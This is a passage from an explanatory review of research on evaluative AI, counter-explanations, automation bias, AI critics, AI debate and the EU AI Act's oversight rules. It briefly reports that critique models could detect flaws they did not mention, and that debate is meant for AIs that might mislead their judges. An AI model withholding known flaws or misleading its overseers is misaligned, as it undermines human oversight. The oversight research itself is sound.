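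Hiding the recommendation of an AI that is right 95% of the time also withholds valuable information, and users who have to work out the answer from lists of evidence will sometimes get it wrong. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale. Evaluative AI is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by people who are accountable for them and have time to explore the options. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more mental effort.

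*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a later position paper, proposes building such systems on computational argumentation, which formally represents how arguments support and attack one another. It also envisages several models with different sources and styles of reasoning deliberating together, which could bring in evidence that a single model would miss.

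### A test that favoured evaluative AI

Le and colleagues tested Miller's idea with their house-price model, which uses weight of evidence to predict whether a house's price is low, medium or high. Their 302 online participants considered 12 houses, each described by six features, and divided 100 points between the three price bands according to how likely each seemed. The model was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

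One group saw the model's recommended price band and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the recommendation or the name of the band. A third group used evaluative AI, which gave no recommendation but let them view the evidence for and against every band. In the table, the discrimination measure *d*′ is calculated from the published averages.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence on every band |
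|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Chose another answer when the model was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| *d*′ | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Compared with the recommendation, evaluative AI reduced over-reliance by 21 percentage points and increased under-reliance by 7 points. Because *d*′ also rose, greater caution alone does not explain the change. Just hiding the recommendation was much less successful. People who saw unlabelled evidence had to guess which price band it supported, and many seem to have given up and relied on the features of the house instead.

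*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a newer comparison of recommendations and evaluative AI, also uses *d*′ as a main outcome, along with a measure of how readily people say yes. It had 290 participants.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence in an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Evaluative AI improved the score by a small but statistically significant amount. Someone who was 50% confident in every answer would score 0.25, which is better than any of the three groups scored. The groups did badly partly because the model helping them was wrong half the time.

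That artificial error rate also favoured evaluative AI. When the model was right, people with evaluative AI were correct about 7 percentage points less often than people with a recommendation. When it was wrong, they avoided its answer 21 points more often, but they could still pick the wrong one of the two remaining price bands. If they picked the right one in all those extra cases, the two approaches would produce equally many correct answers at a model accuracy of about 76%. If they picked it in half of them, that accuracy would be about 61%.

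Some of the 53% may have made the model's mistake independently, and the experiment had no group without AI to show how often that happened. However, people could often work out the hidden answer by looking for the price band with the strongest evidence.

Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices for the same houses. People with evaluative AI referred to the evidence more often than the other groups did. Some noticed that the evidence for two bands was about equally strong and inferred that the model was uncertain. But evidence can mislead people even when the AI gives no recommendation. For one house, every feature favoured the medium band and there was strong evidence against the high band. Every participant with evaluative AI chose medium, but the right answer was high.

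### A test that found no benefit

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested Miller's idea more strictly, with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read descriptions of four real people, covering 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work, and estimated the probability that each person's income was above the median. The AI's help came from a simple statistical model, whose estimates fell on the correct side of 50% for 15 of the 20 people described in the experiment.

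One group had no AI, and another saw only the model's estimated probability. A third group saw the evidence for and against a high income, with no estimate. A fourth saw both the estimate and the evidence. The fifth group, which Kornowicz designed to represent evaluative AI, saw no estimate and had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it. The evidence came from a feature-attribution method, and GPT-4o turned it into text to accompany the charts.

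| Help from the AI | People | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Estimate only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Estimate and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The overall test found no significant difference in Brier scores between the groups (*p* = 0.154 after correction for multiple tests). Evaluative AI showed no sign of helping, since the group with evidence on request had the worst average. The estimate-only group had the best, and the gap between the two was about three times its standard error. Comparing the best and worst of five groups exaggerates the evidence of harm, however. The evidence-on-request group's scores also varied the most, and the overall test used ranks, which give little weight to how bad the worst scores are.

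Of the 91 people with evidence on request, 57 opened both sides for all four estimates. The other 34 skipped at least some of the evidence, as Miller had feared. When participants described how they had decided, people without AI mentioned 3.1 personal characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 for people with evidence on request. Kornowicz suggests that users may have handed some of their thinking over to the AI, even though it never told them what to conclude. They may instead have written about the AI rather than listing characteristics, since half of them mentioned it.

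### Why the two tests disagree

Showing evidence only on request explains part of the difference. In Le and colleagues' interface, evidence was on the screen from the start, and a menu let people switch between price bands. The closest match in Kornowicz's experiment is therefore the group that always saw evidence and no estimate. Its Brier score was 0.016 better than that of the group that saw both, compared with an improvement of 0.023 in Le and colleagues' house-price experiment. With groups of this size, the margin of error on Kornowicz's figure is about ±0.033. The two experiments don't really conflict on this comparison, because Kornowicz's result is consistent with both no benefit and a benefit like the one Le and colleagues found.

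People who could request evidence did worse on average than the group with no AI, and the buttons can't fully explain that either. Those who never clicked them worked without help, so they should have done about as well as the group with no AI. Opening only one side of the evidence could have misled some people, but chance may also have contributed, because each person made only four estimates.

Accuracy is another likely reason. Hiding a model's answer does little harm when the answer is wrong half the time, as it was for the 12 houses. In the house-price experiment, evaluative AI would break even at a model accuracy between 61% and 76%. Kornowicz's model was right 75% of the time, near the top of that range. The break-even accuracy may differ between tasks, but a result close to zero is roughly what one would expect from these figures.

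The recommendations also contained different amounts of information. Le and colleagues' model recommended a price band without a probability that it was right. Kornowicz's model gave a probability, which was what participants had to provide. Anyone who copied it for all 20 people would have scored 0.178, better than the average of every group except the one that saw only the estimate. People who saw only the evidence had to combine up to 20 characteristics in their heads to arrive at the same number.

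The house-price experiment could not have shown this advantage, because it had no group that received only a recommendation. Its comparison group also had to consider evidence, and in Kornowicz's experiment, people given an estimate and evidence did no better than people without AI. Evaluative AI may therefore compare well with a recommendation that comes with a complicated explanation, but poorly with a plain, well-calibrated probability.

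The number of options also matters. With three price bands, evidence about a second band can reveal a strong alternative that the recommendation and its explanation would leave out. When the only question is whether an income is above or below the median, evidence against one answer is evidence for the other, so showing both sides can't reveal a further alternative.

Miller intended evaluative AI for experts who choose between several options and are accountable for the result. Both tests used laypeople, and participants in Kornowicz's test spent less than a minute on each estimate. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) instead applied evaluative AI in a long clinical case study, which the next section covers.

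## Evidence from professionals and people who check AI output

Experts should be better than laypeople at judging reasons against AI advice because they can check more of them. But apart from the doctors in the trust-timed experiments, nearly everyone given such reasons in the experiments so far was a layperson. Studies of professionals are fewer and often very small, and many test ordinary explanations that support the AI's advice.

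### Therapists assessing stroke patients

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew compared seven therapists, with an average of almost 13 years of experience, with ten students who had none. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They scored how well the patient reached the target, or whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning the trunk. They gave a first score, saw the AI's score with an explanation, and then gave a final score.

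In one condition, participants saw a chart of the three movement features that most influenced the AI's score. In the other, they saw the same chart with counterfactual explanations in words. For example, the AI would have changed its score from full to limited range of motion if two measurements of the shoulder and elbow had been lower. Each participant scored eight videos in each condition, and the AI was wrong on five of the eight. The table shows what changed when the counterfactuals were added, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

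| | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in acceptance of wrong scores | 11 of 35 (31 points) | 28 of 50 (56 points) |
| Fall in acceptance of right scores | 6 of 21 (29 points) | 4 of 30 (13 points) |
| Break-even accuracy | 52% | 81% |

The therapists became less willing to accept correct and incorrect scores by almost the same amount, which looks like general caution. The students seem to have been more selective, although one would expect experts to be more selective than novices. But the therapists made only 21 decisions with correct advice in each condition, so two or three different answers would change this comparison.

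The abstract reports a 21% reduction in over-reliance, which matches the net gain in right decisions (29 of 136). That gain depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong. In ordinary testing, the same models had F1 scores of 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation. If those scores mean the models were right about 86% of the time, and people reacted to the counterfactuals as they did in this study, the therapists would make about 20 more wrong decisions per 100 and the students about four more.

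These counts include mistakes that participants would have made without the AI. Lee and Chew also compared people's final scores with their own first scores, which avoids that problem. After wrong advice, the therapists' F1 score fell by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 with counterfactuals, while the students' fell by 18.0 and 14.0. The students' four-point improvement is hard to reconcile with their accepting wrong scores 56 points less often. Perhaps their first scores already differed from the AI's more often in the counterfactual condition. If so, the counterfactuals helped less than the counts suggest. Expertise did protect people on this measure, since wrong advice lowered the therapists' scores much less than the students'.

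Counterfactuals raised the average time per decision from 57 to 75 seconds, and participants found that version more frustrating and less useful. They rated their trust in it at 45 out of 100, compared with 74 for the chart alone. Lee and Chew note that 45 is closer to the AI's actual accuracy of 37.5%. But any message that lowered trust in the AI would have moved the rating in the same direction, so the result doesn't show that participants had learned to estimate its accuracy.

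### Evidence that clinicians can judge for themselves

Clinicians often check one another's suggestions by citing research. Qian Yang of Cornell University and colleagues started from this practice in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023). They used GPT-3 to find published evidence on whether an AI suggestion was sound and applied to the patient. For example, an objection might be that the main trial of a recommended drug excluded patients with kidney disease. A doctor can easily check this, because they can look up the trial and know whether the patient has kidney disease.

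The researchers built prototypes for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. According to Healio's *AI offers medical advice to clinicians like a colleague* (2023), the clinicians they interviewed appreciated the evidence, but this qualitative study did not measure whether they would have rejected more wrong suggestions. The tool's effect also depends on which papers it selects. Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors trust by giving advice like a colleague* describes it as pointing out research that supports the decision. A tool that did only that would give supporting explanations with references. The abstract describes a more balanced tool, which also shows when the evidence for a suggestion is weak.

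For the Norwegian case study in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, researchers spent 18 months following a team developing an AI that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. They also observed clinicians using the working system. The developers expected to need technical explanations of the model. When they asked clinicians what they wanted explained, the clinicians couldn't say, so the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions.

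The clinicians were slightly worried about the second infant, but the AI put the risk at 1%, and one of them asked what in the video the prediction was based on. The developers then made a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch. For the third infant, the overall predicted risk was 8%, but the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed those seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when it occurs alone.

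The researchers interpret this graph as a form of Miller's evaluative AI, although it contains no written arguments. It can still work like a counter-explanation, because the peaks show where to look for evidence against a low overall prediction, and the low stretches show where to look for evidence against a high one.

The hardest case was the eighth infant, whom the clinicians considered low-risk but the AI put at 76% risk. One clinician said, "My first thought is: what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did not do well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

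Professionals should respond to a disagreement this way, but the study can't show that the response was right. It involved three clinicians and nine infants, and clinicians usually can't make a confident diagnosis until a child is between one and two years old. The hospital also allowed the team to show predictions only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The clinicians therefore always formed their own opinion first, and this form of cognitive forcing may have mattered as much as the graph.

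### Screening innovation proposals

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, gives some idea of what happens when evaluators have little time. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises, and asked 228 people to screen 48 real proposals from its 2024 health challenge. Of these people, 156 were students or recent graduates and 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, although press reports call all of them experienced evaluators.

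GPT-4 assessed each proposal on five criteria and recommended passing 20 of the 48. Three criteria were factual, such as whether a prototype existed, and two were matters of judgement, such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a bare recommendation, and a recommendation with a written rationale. The table shows how often their decisions agreed with GPT-4's, including decisions made without seeing its recommendation.

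| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on matters of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Rationales clearly affected only rejections on matters of judgement. This fits Nikeghbal and colleagues' finding that LLMs give up right answers more readily when arguments are hard to check. A screener can look for a prototype in the application but can't look up whether the idea deserves a reviewer's time. Expertise did not protect people from the effect on these rejections, which was similar for MIT Solve's own screeners and the students.

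Agreeing with GPT-4 was not necessarily a mistake, because the screeners may have been too lenient. Without AI, they passed 68% of the proposals, whereas MIT Solve usually passes about half at this stage. GPT-4's verdicts also depended on the researchers' choice of cut-off, which they call somewhat arbitrary. It rejected any proposal it gave less than a 75% chance of meeting each criterion, a figure chosen so that more than half would fail.

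Lane and colleagues assessed the quality of the decisions by comparing them with the ratings of outside judges. People given bare recommendations chose better proposals than either people with no AI or people who also got rationales. A later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. Adding a rationale did not help in either version, but the versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI.

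The newest version makes the strongest claim, that "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). An override is productive when someone rejects a recommendation that is wrong. Evaluators given rationales rejected substantially more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. The panel had four members, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, so a recommendation counted as "wrong" when GPT-4 disagreed with four people about whether an early idea was promising.

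The task left little time for checking. Each of the five criteria had a rationale of about 200 words. Reading all five would take about four minutes, but the screen showed a countdown of two and a half minutes for the whole decision. In the first version of the paper, among people shown rationales, those who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule GPT-4's factual rejections. Looking at the evidence may have led them to disagree, or they may have already disagreed and looked for reasons to support their view.

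When an AI recommends rejecting a proposal, a rationale that criticizes the proposal is a supporting explanation because it defends the AI's recommendation. A counter-explanation would argue for accepting the proposal. Okoone reports that the researchers suggest testing reasons to accept and reject a proposal side by side, so this study shows why a counter-explanation might be needed but doesn't show that one would work.

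Other recent studies suggest that explanations can take the place of checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they considered an AI's advice on a shift plan. With an explanation on the screen, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They liked having explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues found that written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on the AI without changing their accuracy.

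Doctors may benefit slightly more from such explanations. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which LLM-written explanations did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy over showing them the AI's prediction alone. But the explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask for another test or a colleague's opinion.

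### Machine-written critiques

People who check AI output for a living, unlike doctors or screeners, judge whether an answer, a summary or a piece of code is good enough. Companies use many of these judgements to train new models. As models take on harder work, the checkers miss more mistakes. AI developers have therefore trained models to write critiques, which are counter-explanations about an AI's work rather than its advice.

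In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise short summaries that answered a question about a text. People who saw a few of these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries. Checkers found the planted flaw in 27% of cases without critiques and 45% with them.

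Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws they did not mention. A critique that mentions no flaws is therefore less reassuring than it seems, even when the model can detect them.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert bugs into the code and describe them, then used the results as training data. On code with naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to those by human reviewers in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than the reviewers.

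The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how thorough a critique was, but a critic that listed more problems reported more false bugs as well as more real ones. Reviewers who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so their contribution was mainly to remove false alarms. This is encouraging for counter-explanations because it means people with the right skills can tell many bad objections from good ones.

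However, the main tests used code with known bugs, so they provide much less evidence of how reviewers respond to critiques of correct code. When an AI is usually right, the harm done by counter-explanations depends on that response. False alarms on correct work still vary greatly between models, as they did in the earlier test on database queries.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes people verifying factual statements in AI output with help from an AI fact-checker. The help made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They relied on it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found. Si and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion about Wikipedia paragraphs, using a much weaker model.

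The same researchers used the AI's rating when the AI was confident and human ratings when it was not, which gave better results than relying on either alone. Counter-explanations would likewise suit cases where the AI is unsure, because they are more often justified there.

Software companies already use critics in daily work. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), OpenAI described an automated reviewer that comments on proposed code changes. Its developers accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop reading comments from a reviewer that is often wrong. Programmers changed their code after about half of its comments, which shows that they took many of them seriously. But some of those changes may have been unnecessary, and programmers may have ignored some correct comments.

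Code is a favourable case because a programmer can often test an objection by running the program. Doctors, judges and recruitment managers rarely have such a quick test. No published study appears to have measured how well these professionals tell right advice from wrong when a system in routine use gives them counter-explanations. The closest studies use simulated advice, prototypes or decisions the professionals have already made.

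### Debate between AI systems

A critique gives the person checking an answer only the arguments against it, with no rebuttal. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for different answers over several turns and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that each system will expose the other's false claims. In a two-sided explanation, the two arguments usually do not respond to each other.

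Most debate experiments use questions about a long story that the debaters can read but the judge cannot. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

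Debate may also work on questions where people already have strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% compared with a single AI adviser, and it helped sceptics as well as people with mainstream views.

These comparisons are less favourable to debate than they first appear, because in the two experiments with stories the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. An AI that chooses the answer it thinks is right would be a much better source of advice. A judge who is right 84% or 88% of the time after hearing a debate would do worse than someone who accepted every answer from an AI that was right 95% of the time. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how far to trust the AI, or when there is reason to think it might be trying to mislead.

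### Reviews and legal requirements

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. They found that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that get people to verify the advice themselves. Counter-explanations are one way to attempt this, but the recommendation is based mostly on evidence that more checking reduces errors, not on tests of messages that argue against the advice.

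The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats automation bias as a risk to people's ability to make their own decisions. It cites early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A counter-explanation can make an error easier to notice, but it won't help much if the software makes it tedious to fix.

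Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on the output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and mentions systems that give recommendations in particular.

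Article 14 does not require counter-explanations or any other specific remedy, and a provider might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a training course or a general warning. The third experiment by Vicente and Matute suggests that this would not be enough, since people who knew roughly how often the AI failed still followed many of its wrong recommendations. Under a stricter reading, compliance would depend on whether overseers catch errors, which a provider could test with cases whose answers are known.

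The Act, as passed in 2024, required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
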